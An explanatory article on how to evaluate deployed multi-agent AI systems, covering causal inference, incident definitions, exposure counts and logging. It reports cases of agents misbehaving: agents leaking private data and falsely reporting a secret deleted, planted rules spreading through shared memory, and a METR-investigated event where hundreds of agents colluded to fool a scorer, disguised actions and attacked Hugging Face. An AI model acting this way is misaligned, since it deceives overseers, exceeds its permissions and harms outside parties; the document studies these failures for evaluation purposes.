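# Evaluating deployed multi-agent AI systems: uncontrolled case studies, before-and-after comparisons and controlled trials

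## What an evaluation of a deployed multi-agent system has to compare

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database or a payment service, to work towards a goal over several steps. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share memory or act on the same resources. A deployment is one such system that an organisation has installed to do real work for users, with its own models, tools, permissions and human operators.

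The people who run a deployment want to know how often it goes wrong and whether the safeguards they have added work. A safeguard is anything that prevents, catches or limits harmful or wrong actions, such as a permission limit, an approval step, a monitor or a written rule. Often the only evidence they have is the record of one system over a few months, with nothing to compare it to.

### How a deployment differs from a benchmark run

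Researchers mostly measure agents on benchmarks, which fix a set of tasks, an environment with its tools and instructions, and a scoring rule. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, argue that this static design makes benchmarks uninformative about the value of intervening during live work, for instance by having a person or a stronger model check an agent's next action.

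A deployed multi-agent system keeps running from one task to the next. Its agents write notes into memory that other agents read weeks later, so one wrong entry can cause trouble long after the task that produced it. The agents also share budgets and files. Human operators correct mistakes as they come up and learn which outputs to distrust, and the vendor occasionally replaces the underlying model.

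The work changes too, partly in response to the system. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives a worked example in which people use a single model to draft emails. Two models each produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the newer model succeeds 70% of the time and the older one 30%. The newer model also writes more excellent drafts, which encourage users to bring it harder requests next. Of the 90 users who continue to a second round, 80 bring the newer model a difficult request, compared with 10 for the older one. Averaged over the two rounds, the newer model succeeds about 81% of the time and the older one about 87%, even though the newer model is at least as good on each kind of request. Staff who come to trust a group of agents may well start handing over difficult cases they used to keep for themselves.

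*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of how organisations run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 306 survey responses, it kept the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. Agents in most of these systems had limited autonomy. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some agents only made recommendations, which engineers then carried out. Of the surveyed systems, 59% combined several models, but this figure does not show how many contained several agents.

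Human checking was part of the evaluation in 74% of the surveyed systems, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside a human. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which are live comparisons of two versions. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agents with a non-agent alternative, and 26% thought that no meaningful baseline existed. For example, one human-resources agent had replaced a mixture of staff work and older software that was hard to measure as a whole. Feedback could also be slow, and one team learned about its insurance agent's errors through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Some teams kept old models running next to new ones because an upgrade had broken their workflows.

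These percentages need some care because survey questions were optional (31 respondents answered the one on evaluation methods), participants came largely through the researchers' own networks and events, and the data are about a year old. Pan and colleagues offer the results as qualitative evidence and warn against reading them as fixed prevalence estimates. Even so, if a human intervenes every few steps, the error rate reflects the agents and the humans together, and it can change because the humans changed. And if a team never measured its old way of working, it has no record of how things went without the agents, which makes it easy to skip the measurement again when it adds a safeguard.

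### Six purchasing agents and four questions

Suppose a company runs six purchasing agents. Each one takes orders from a shared queue and handles them from request to payment. The agents all read and write the same supplier file, which holds prices and bank details, and they spend from the same budget. Together they handle 500 orders a week, and every order ends in a payment.

About 5 of those payments a week are wrongful, which means they go to the wrong payee, are for the wrong amount, or are duplicates. Each wrongful payment is an incident, an event that meets a written definition of an unwanted outcome. The 500 orders are the exposure count, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Dividing incidents by exposure count gives the rate, 5/500, or 1%. The exposure count matters because the company's business may grow. If it handled 1,000 orders a week and made 10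 wrongful payments, the number of incidents would have doubled, but the agents would be as error-prone as before.

The company then adds a safeguard. From a certain Monday, no agent can pay until a second agent from the group has approved the payment. Managers might now ask any of four questions:

- Can this failure happen?
- How often does it happen here?
- Did it become rarer after the safeguard arrived?
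- Did the safeguard make it rarer?

One well-documented wrongful payment is enough to show that the failure can happen. To measure how often it happens, the company has to count cases using the same definition every week and divide by the number of opportunities for the failure to occur. To find out whether it became rarer, the company has to compare the rate in the weeks before the Monday with the rate in the weeks after.

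It is harder to tell whether the safeguard made wrongful payments rarer, which is what most managers care about because the approval step costs time and money. The rate can fall for other reasons, or stay level despite an effective safeguard because the orders got harder in the meantime. To credit the safeguard with a fall in incidents after the Monday, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it.

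### The effect of a safeguard

Statisticians have a compact way of writing this down. Take one week of the purchasing system, and let Y be the number of wrongful payments in it. Y(1) is the number that would occur with the approval rule in force, and Y(0) is the number that would occur in the same week, with the same orders and the same agents, without the rule. These are the two potential outcomes. The effect of the safeguard in that week is

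Y(1) − Y(0),

and a negative value means that the rule prevented wrongful payments.

Suppose the rule is in force for a week and the records show 2 wrongful payments, so Y(1) = 2. Y(0) is then the counterfactual, the number of wrongful payments the same system would have made that week without the rule. If Y(0) is 5, the effect is −3. If Y(0) is 2, for example because a troublesome supplier had gone out of business, the effect is zero. If Y(0) is 1, the effect is +1 and the rule made things worse, perhaps because the paying agents check less carefully when another agent checks after them. The payment records are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

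Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect itself. Holland still thought causal knowledge was possible, and people infer causes from single cases every day. In his example, someone flicks a light switch, sees the lamp come on, and is confident that the switch caused it. They are confident only because the lamp was steadily off beforehand, and they wouldn't be if it had been flickering by itself. The purchasing system's results also vary by themselves. If wrongful payments occur independently at an average of 5 a week, about one week in eight will have 2 or fewer even if nothing changes.

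Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume stability. Comparing a single unit before and after treatment gives the treatment's effect if the outcome without treatment does not depend on when it is measured, and if the earlier untreated period does not affect the later outcome. Both assumptions may be reasonable for a piece of laboratory equipment, but they are doubtful for the purchasing agents, because the orders and models change over time and errors from the old weeks remain in the supplier file during the new ones.

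The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units rather than the effect on a particular one. If treatment was assigned soundly, the difference between the mean outcomes of the treated and untreated groups estimates this average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Because a deployment is one system, it does not provide the many units this method requires.

Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Suppose a clerk used to glance over large payments and stopped when the approval rule came in. Comparing the company's records from before and after the change would then measure the rule against the clerk's checks, and a disappointing result might only mean that the clerk was good at spotting problems.

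### Confounders, interference and the unit of replication

A confounder is something other than the safeguard that affects the outcome and differs between the conditions or periods compared. If the vendor upgrades the agents' model in the same week that the approval rule starts, the upgrade is a confounder, because a better model might have cut wrongful payments without any rule. A clean-up of the supplier file that week would also be a confounder, as would a quarter-end rush that fell entirely before the rule started.

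Confounders accumulate quickly in real deployments. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports on a single-agent system that one human operator used to develop software for eight months. Over those months, new generations of models arrived, the tools improved and the operator learned, all of which the paper acknowledges improve outcomes independently of the memory system under study.

Random assignment deals with confounders by letting chance decide which cases get the safeguard. Sawarni and colleagues did this for a review step much like the purchasing company's, though with single agents on benchmarks. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, chance decided whether a second model reviewed the call or it went straight through. Because this choice was unrelated to how hard the call was, a difference in the final results beyond what chance would produce comes from the review. On one benchmark,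 a simulated phone, reviewing calls that involved time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool within that group, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers looked at 49 groups of calls and did not correct the intervals for that, so the timestamp result still needs to be confirmed. But it suggests that the effect of approval at the purchasing company may be an average over payments where approval helps a great deal and others where it does nothing.

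The analysis assumes that one task does not influence another. This is reasonable for separate simulated tasks, but the six purchasing agents' tasks constantly affect one another.

Interference occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome. Suppose the company requires approval for a random half of its orders, and a reviewing agent corrects a wrong account number in the supplier file. Unreviewed orders to the same supplier now go to the right account as well. Suppose also that wrongful payments would have stayed at 1% without the rule, but fall to 0.4% in the reviewed half and 0.6% in the unreviewed half. The measured difference is 0.2 percentage points, although the rule lowered the rate in the reviewed half by 0.6 points. Interference can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If reviewing takes up the agents' time and they rush the unreviewed orders, wrongful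 payments rise in that half and the measured difference grows.

Without interference, order number 1 has two potential outcomes, one with approval and one without. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of infants in one household. If one child's treatment can affect another child's health, each child's potential outcome has to list the treatments of all the children. For the purchasing system, that means writing Y₁(a₁, a₂, …, a₅₀₀), where each a is 1 if that order gets approval and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ such lists. The two that matter most to the managers are approval for every order and approval for none, because they are choosing between those policies. A test that gives approval to only some of the orders in one system doesn't observe the outcome of either policy.

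The unit of replication is the smallest thing that an analyst can count as an independent observation. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, separate the experimental unit, which the researcher assigns to a condition, from the observational unit, on which the researcher takes measurements. Weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten measurements, but still only one mouse of each sex. They count units as genuine replicates only if the researcher assigns each one independently, applies the treatment to each one independently, and keeps them from influencing each other. When these conditions aren't met, they suggest moving up a level to a larger unit. In a sample of 200 animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring, they found that only 22% had clearly replicated the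 correct unit.

Ten weeks of purchasing records on either side of the Monday hold 10,000 orders, which is a large sample for describing the error rate. For the effect of the approval rule, however, the orders are only observational units, because the company switched one system once. Counting agents instead of orders does not help, because the agents share a supplier file too. The natural unit is the run, which is one complete execution of a whole agent population from a fresh start, because agents within a run share a history, as Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) point out in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. The live deployment is a single long run. Lazic and colleagues also allow dividing time into periods and assigning the periods to conditions at random. Whether one week of purchasing is independent enough of the week before depends on how much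 the agents' memory carries over.

### Matching the design to the question

Three kinds of study are common. In an uncontrolled study, evaluators observe a system without a comparison condition. In a before-and-after comparison, they compare one system's outcomes before and after a change. In a controlled comparison, they run conditions that differ only in the factor under test, either side by side or in an assigned order.

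A controlled comparison is not always possible, and demanding one for everything would be wasteful. Victora, Habicht and Bryce (2004) argue in *Evidence-Based Public Health* that certain non-randomised designs are often the only feasible option for evaluating large health programmes and may still provide valid evidence. The table gives the minimum that each question about the purchasing agents requires.

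| Question | Least demanding design | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | Uncontrolled study of a single case | One wrongful payment, documented well enough to confirm it |
| How often does it happen here? | Uncontrolled study with counts | A fixed definition of a wrongful payment and the number of orders |
| Did it become rarer after the safeguard? | Before-and-after comparison | The same definition and the same kind of count in both periods |
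| Did the safeguard make it rarer? | Before-and-after comparison with a credible estimate of Y(0); a controlled comparison where stability is doubtful | Evidence of what would have happened without approval, such as a similar system that never adopted it |

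## What one uncontrolled deployment study can establish

Records from a single deployment, with nothing to compare it to, can show that a failure is possible, how a particular failure unfolded, that the agents can complete a certain task, and how often something happened in that system during the study. They can't show how common the failure is elsewhere, which of two systems is better, or what caused a change in the failure rate.

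### Failures that a single example proves

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in six agents on two servers of the chat service Discord. Each agent had its own virtual machine, kept its memory between conversations, and could run commands and handle email. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail, for instance by impersonating an agent's owner or inventing an urgent deadline.

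The paper describes eleven case studies and five failed attempts. One agent gave a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, to a researcher who was not its owner. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but then handed over the whole email that contained it. An agent that had agreed to keep a secret disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox.

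Some of the problems could occur only with more than one agent, so testing agents one at a time would have missed them. In one case, a researcher planted rules in an agent's memory through a link to a document that the researcher could edit later, and the agent shared the link with a second agent unprompted. In another, two agents correctly judged an email to be fraudulent, but for a bad reason. They trusted the Discord account that the sender claimed to have taken over, and each agent's agreement reinforced the other's mistake.

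Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates. They point out that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence. A rate from this study would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers were looking for weak points and chose freely what to try. The five failed attempts also don't show that the agents resist such attacks, since a differently worded message might have worked.

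The case studies cannot be used to rank the underlying models either. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, but the two groups were on different servers and faced different attacks. The researchers also upgraded the agents' software partway through the study.

### Showing that a task is feasible

One example can also prove that agents are able to do something. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying a few long, messy, real-world tasks in depth, because benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, so a high score may overstate what an agent can do elsewhere. An agent may also fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, which has little to do with its ability.

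Evaluators who run only a few tasks can help the agent past such obstacles, give it a large budget and read its logs closely. This lets them find out what agents can do under favourable conditions before the ability becomes widespread, and so gives institutions time to prepare. Kapoor and colleagues call such studies open-world evaluations and describe them along five dimensions:

- Openness: the agent deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sandbox.
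- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps.
- Number of tasks: there are few enough to inspect each one closely.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- Method of evaluation: the conclusions rest mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs.

A study doesn't have to fit all five. Kapoor and colleagues include Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, but also a long-running attempt to play Pokémon in a sandbox. They do not count every deployment as an evaluation. If a company uses agents to find security flaws, for example, they count it only if the company documents the agents' role systematically and publicly.

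In their own first test, they asked a single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. Humans had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once after the agent lost track of login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

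The logs showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for one, a problem that the successful outcome would have hidden. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, but Apple still approved it, so publication was a fairly weak test of quality.

The test shows that an agent could publish an app with very little help, but not how reliably agents can do so. An agent that succeeds on only one attempt in 20 could still succeed on its first. The researchers had also done two practice runs to fix problems with the setup, which is sensible for finding out what an agent can do at its best but makes the result less typical.

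Kapoor and colleagues concede this limitation and several others. Open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank agents, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. Other researchers will struggle to reproduce them, and repeating one a year later is not a fair comparison if the agent can look up new information online. Reviewers may miss important events in very long logs. Human help also makes it harder to separate the agent's achievement from the researchers', and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. They recommend recording when, why and how people intervene, publishing the logs, and reporting costs and, where possible, success rates for a given budget.

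This is a good reason to use open-world evaluations as an early warning. They are less useful to a company that already runs agents. The purchasing company already knows that its agents can pay invoices, but needs to know how often they pay the wrong ones.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, report on a multi-agent system in commercial use and are careful about what they claim. At MewDesign, an AI design product, five automated workers plan, write, review and release code, then reconcile the records. They coordinate through records in a shared code repository rather than by messaging each other. A person's approval of a change covers only the exact version they saw.

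The researchers audited 50 records that the workers created over about three days in July 2026. Five proposed code changes had reached the point where the system locks a version for testing. Three of these went on to a test release, and the other two stopped earlier. In one episode, someone revised the code after approval, and the reviewing worker refused to rely on the earlier test results.

Pang and colleagues set out in a table what each observation supports. The three completed releases show that this way of coordinating is feasible at MewDesign. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked once, but not how often it fails. The system also has a procedure for recovering from interruptions, but the audit did not test whether it recovers correctly. The researchers do not treat three out of five as a success rate, because the tasks varied and were not a sample. They also make no causal claim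 about productivity, quality or cost, because they had no equivalent work done another way for comparison, and the models and instructions changed over time. All the authors work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer analysed the data.

### Reconstructing a single event

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had no real users, so they were not deployed, but the investigation is an unusually detailed account of many agents going wrong together.

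Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal repository and found that they could leave messages there. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

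The investigators reconstructed this by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check how much they were missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The evidence still had weaknesses. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, although METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. And they had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun part of the event with one thing changed.

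Tracing of this kind can explain one event without a comparison group. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a smaller example in which each step is easier to follow. Wu runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. Many of them use language models and some depend on each other's output, though they are not a team of agents in conversation. One job looks for themes across a collection of notes. A malformed character in some scraped text cut off one of its requests, which returned an error, and the job saved the error message in place of its findings. A language model then read the saved errors and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine update.

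Wu could inspect the mechanism at each link in this chain. It is also clear that the model would have had no errors to turn into a story in that one report if the job had kept its error messages separate from its findings. An investigator who understands the mechanism and can rule out other explanations can be confident about the cause of a single event.

Ruling out other explanations can take a long time. When backups to an external disk failed for 60 days, Wu considered six explanations in turn, and the data contradicted each one. The operating system turned out to be denying scheduled jobs access to the disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

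An investigator can also start the causal chain too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated with AI tools, and finds that the original fault often came before the step that human reviewers had labelled as decisive.

Suppose one of the six purchasing agents acts on a forged email and changes a supplier's bank details in the shared file. Three weeks later, another agent pays the wrong account. The file's history shows that the second agent took the account number from the first agent's entry. If nobody else changed that entry, the company can conclude that the forged email caused this wrongful payment.

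The company might then require a phone call before any change of bank details. To see how much this could help, it traces all 20 wrongful payments from the past four weeks and finds that 6 began with a false change of bank details. If the calls had caught all 6 and changed nothing else, there would have been 14 wrongful payments in 2,000 orders, a rate of 0.7% instead of 1%. But staff may skip some calls, and delays may lead agents to pay some invoices twice. The rule's average effect includes any new problems it creates, which don't appear in a trace of old failures.

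METR's data have a similar gap. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the message board. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which plausibly explains their behavior. But estimating how much an impossible task raises the chance of joining an attack would also require knowing how many agents with impossible tasks never used the board.

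METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The August investigation didn't cover these questions or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. It explains how the attack happened, but doesn't establish which safeguard would have stopped it.

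### Counting incidents in one system

Wu's paper also shows what an operator can learn by counting incidents. It covers 22 between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu included only failures that reached the live system, continued for some time while every automated indicator looked normal, and had a completed written analysis. This excluded crashes that were immediately obvious.

This works out at nearly three incidents a week, but the rate includes only silent failures that someone eventually noticed and wrote up. As Wu acknowledges, it leaves out any failure that was still silent when the study ended. The paper reports that failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, although it also describes a nine-hour outage during which all the alarms failed. The 60-day failure lasted longer than the study period, so whether it belongs in the count depends on whether one dates a failure by its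 start or its discovery.

The length of the records can also be misleading. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that drawing 21 historical cases from logs spanning nine months, as one study did, is not the same as observing a deployment for nine months.

Roughly 70% of Wu's incidents were found when a person read the assistant's output and noticed something odd. Automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure that the tests caught would not have become a silent incident. The 70% also depends on who was reading. Wu set aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would. A less attentive owner of the same system would have found fewer incidents, and the system would have looked more reliable.

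The assistant had hundreds of automated checks to keep it working as intended. Partway through the study, Wu audited them against the first 15 incidents, asking whether the checks in place at the time could have caught each one, why they hadn't, and whether checks added afterwards would block the same class of failure. The original checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning of two. The later checks would block the same class of failure for 13 of the 15. Wu concludes that audits are effective at preventing repeat failures but do not predict new ones.

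The 0% is nearly built into the way Wu selected the incidents, because a fault that a check catches in advance leaves no incident to audit. Suppose 100 faults arose and the checks stopped 85 of them. The other 15 would become incidents, and an audit of those 15 could easily give a prevention rate of 0%. If only 15 faults had arisen and the checks had stopped none, the audit would give the same 0%. To tell these situations apart, Wu would need a record of the faults that the checks stopped.

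The result could have been slightly above zero, for instance if a suitable check had existed but someone had forgotten to switch it on. According to Wu, 12 of the 15 incidents involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. This helps explain why those incidents got through, but it doesn't show how many others the checks prevented.

The 87% figure is more informative. It is the share of incidents for which Wu judged that the new checks offered at least half protection against the same class of failure, not the share of repeat failures that the checks blocked in practice. Wu got more direct evidence by deliberately introducing 16 faults, ten of which were replays of known incidents. The checks did not catch all of them on the first run, so Wu added more checks, and eventually all 16 were caught. This shows that the checks work on these faults, but not how well they would work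 on different ones.

All these figures also depend on a classification that nobody independent repeated. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, operated the system, wrote up the incidents and classified them. Wu estimates that other observers might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents count as silent failures. Leaving out three would reduce the total from 22 to 19. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), a study of a single agent, has the same weakness, because one of its authors took part in the eight incidents it covers and was the only person to classify them.

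This matters more for the share of incidents in each category, which depends on how the operators define the categories, than for showing that a failure happened. Readers can check the account of the fabricated crisis, for example, against the logs. Wu has published all 22 analyses, so others can reclassify them. It would be better still to set the coding rules and count exposure before collecting incidents.

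### From one system to others

Even a very accurate count describes only the system it came from. Suppose the purchasing company examines 10,000 orders and finds 100 wrongful payments. If the orders were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval covers only chance variation within the company's own system. Data from one company cannot show how much error rates vary between companies. Another firm with different suppliers and staff might have a rate of 0.1% or 5%, and examining another 10,000 orders from the first company would not reduce that uncertainty.

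Wu similarly expects the types of failure to appear in comparable systems, but does not claim that their frequencies will be the same. That seems right for the fabricated crisis, since any system that feeds error messages to a language model as if they were data runs the same kind of risk. How often such fabrications happen depends on how often errors occur and where the system sends them.

Ranking systems by comparing separate case studies has the same problem. If a second company finds wrongful payments in 2% of its orders, its agents may be worse, they may get harder orders, or the company may check more carefully. The two studies don't show which of these explains the result.

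A single deployment also makes it hard to say why the number of incidents changed. Partway through the study, Wu adopted a rule of trying to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one. Wu reports that incidents became less frequent over the next five weeks, but cautions that other factors may have contributed. A broader count, of error signals that never reached a person in a usable form, continued to rise at a roughly constant rate throughout the study. So it isn't clear that the system became more reliable, let alone that the rule was responsible.

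### Failures that nobody has seen

Wu reports no recorded recurrence of any failure whose lesson had become an automatic code scan. How much this should reassure operators depends on how many opportunities those failures had to recur.

Suppose that each order has the same chance p of a certain failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, find the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

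(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

Suppose the purchasing agents have handled 1,500 orders without paying a company under sanctions. The upper limit on the rate of such payments is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. At 500 orders a week, a rate of 0.2% would mean one such payment a week on average. Three clean weeks are weak evidence, because a failure that frequent has about a 5% chance of not showing up in three weeks. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the company would need 30,000 clean orders, which would take more than a year.

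Medical researchers use the same calculation to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller safety study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected a few cases anyway, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive the drug.

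The limit also holds only if someone notices every failure. If the company detects only half of its payments to sanctioned firms, the limit on the true rate doubles to 0.4%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore tells researchers who see no events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. A failure like Wu's 60-day one could easily still be hidden after three weeks of purchasing.

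Dependence between orders weakens the limit further. Suppose the 1,500 orders went to 150 suppliers, ten to each, and the agents decide whether a supplier is under sanctions by reading its entry in the shared file. The ten payments to a supplier are then either all right or all wrong, depending on its entry. The company has therefore made only 150 independent observations, and the limit is 3/150, or 2%, ten times as high as before.

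The dependence can be even stronger if a failure arises only when the vendor releases a faulty model, because it may then affect every order at once. In that case, three weeks with one version of the model provide only one observation of whether a model is faulty. With n = 1, the approximation no longer works, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%. The Hugging Face attack, which involved roughly 700 agents, shows how one shared resource can lead many agents into the same failure.

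The company can't tell from a record with no failures how strongly the orders depend on each other, because there are no failures to check for clustering. It has to judge this from how the system works, starting with which files, models and budgets the orders share.

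## Recording incidents and exposure during deployment

Wu could count only failures that somebody had noticed and written up, and had no count of the times a failure could have happened but didn't. An organisation that wants to compare failure rates over time has to decide what to record before incidents happen.

### Defining an incident in advance

Managers who have paid for an approval step may be tempted not to count a borderline duplicate payment as an incident. This is harder if they defined an incident before anyone looked at the results. The definition should be specific enough that two people reading the same records would reach the same answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends rules that name observable conditions, such as whether an output violates a stated constraint, over labels like "high quality". Jarmak also advises including borderline examples,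 especially ones on which experts first disagreed.

The purchasing company should define a payment as wrongful only once the money has left its account. It also has to decide how to treat a duplicate payment that the supplier refunds the same day, and whether ten payments to one false account number are ten incidents or one. Recording all ten separately and labelling them with their shared cause is safest, because an analyst can then count either payments or causes.

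*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards. An incident leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. A wrongful payment that the approving agent refuses is a hazard, and the company should record it in a separate column from incidents. If the agents propose five wrongful payments in a week, as they did before the approval rule, and the approving agent refuses three, the combined count of incidents and hazards is still five. The rule then appears to have had no effect, even though incidents fell from five to two.

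If the definition proves unworkable, the company can change it, but should then date the new version and reclassify the old cases under it.

### Choosing the exposure count

The company could divide its wrongful payments by orders, tool calls, messages between agents, or agent-hours (the total time the agents spend working). This choice can change whether the rate rises or falls. Suppose the company compares the ten weeks before and the ten weeks after it tells the agents to look up prices in the supplier file instead of asking each other. After the change, the agents send fewer messages, make more tool calls and spend less time waiting for replies. Wrongful payments fall from 50 to 40.

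| Exposure count | Total, first period | Total, second period | Wrongful payments per 1,000, first period | Wrongful payments per 1,000, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Tool calls | 40,000 | 50,000 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Messages between agents | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 1,250 | 25 | 32 |

The rate of wrongful payments per order fell by 20%, while the rate per message rose by 60% because the number of messages fell faster than the number of wrongful payments. Orders are the right denominator here because every order ends in a payment, and each payment could be wrongful. Messages would be a better denominator for other kinds of incident, such as one agent passing a forged instruction to another.

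A safeguard can also change the exposure count. If the approval rule adds a request and a reply to each order, the agents send 10,000 more messages over ten weeks. Wrongful payments could then rise from the first period's 50 to 60 while the rate fell from 2.5 to 2 per 1,000 messages.

Hospitals have a similar problem when choosing a denominator for infection rates. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* lets them measure infections per 1,000 catheter-days or per 10,000 patient-days. It suggests that patient-days may work better where staff have greatly reduced catheter use, because the remaining catheters may be the high-risk ones. A hospital that removed unnecessary catheters could have fewer infections but a higher rate per catheter-day.

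Retries complicate the count further. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that keeps trying until it finishes the task, stops safely, does something outside its permitted limits, or runs out of attempts. If e is the chance of going outside the limits on each attempt, and h is the chance that the attempt ends the task in any way, the chance of going outside the limits within K attempts is

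(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of finishing properly and a 1% chance of going outside its limits, and otherwise it tries again. The chance that it goes outside its limits is 1% with one attempt, about 9% with up to ten attempts, and 50% with no limit on attempts. A company that raised its retry limit could therefore see more incidents per order even if its agents behaved no differently on each attempt. It should record the number of attempts and the retry limit as well as the incidents.

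Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that they used 17 different units for an attempt, such as a tool call or a minute. Comparing rates in different units requires converting them, so it makes sense to store raw counts for several units.

### Logging every action, including blocked ones

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping timestamped inputs and outputs for every component. These include prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model writes out. The written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision. If a system contains several models, investigators may need the logs of all of them.

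A readable transcript may not show whether an action succeeded. Suppose an agent tells the bank to pay an invoice, the bank pays it, and the agent crashes before saving the confirmation. Another agent sees the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Jarmak recommends logging the instruction, the external result and the saved confirmation as separate events with linked identifiers. The company could then search for payments the bank made but the agents never recorded. The software has to save each entry immediately, because a crash can erase entries still in memory. Jarmak supports this advice with examples from software engineering and acknowledges that they are not a controlled comparison of transcripts and linked event logs.

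The log should also include attempts that failed or that a safeguard blocked, because reports written after harm has occurred tend to leave them out. Bouke also audited 22 reports of incidents in which agents acted outside their permitted limits. Only one happened in deployment, and the others in evaluations, internal tests or training. In 20 of the 22, the agent's action had an effect outside the limits, and the other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. The reports don't include how many forbidden attempts came before the one that succeeded or how many the environment blocked.

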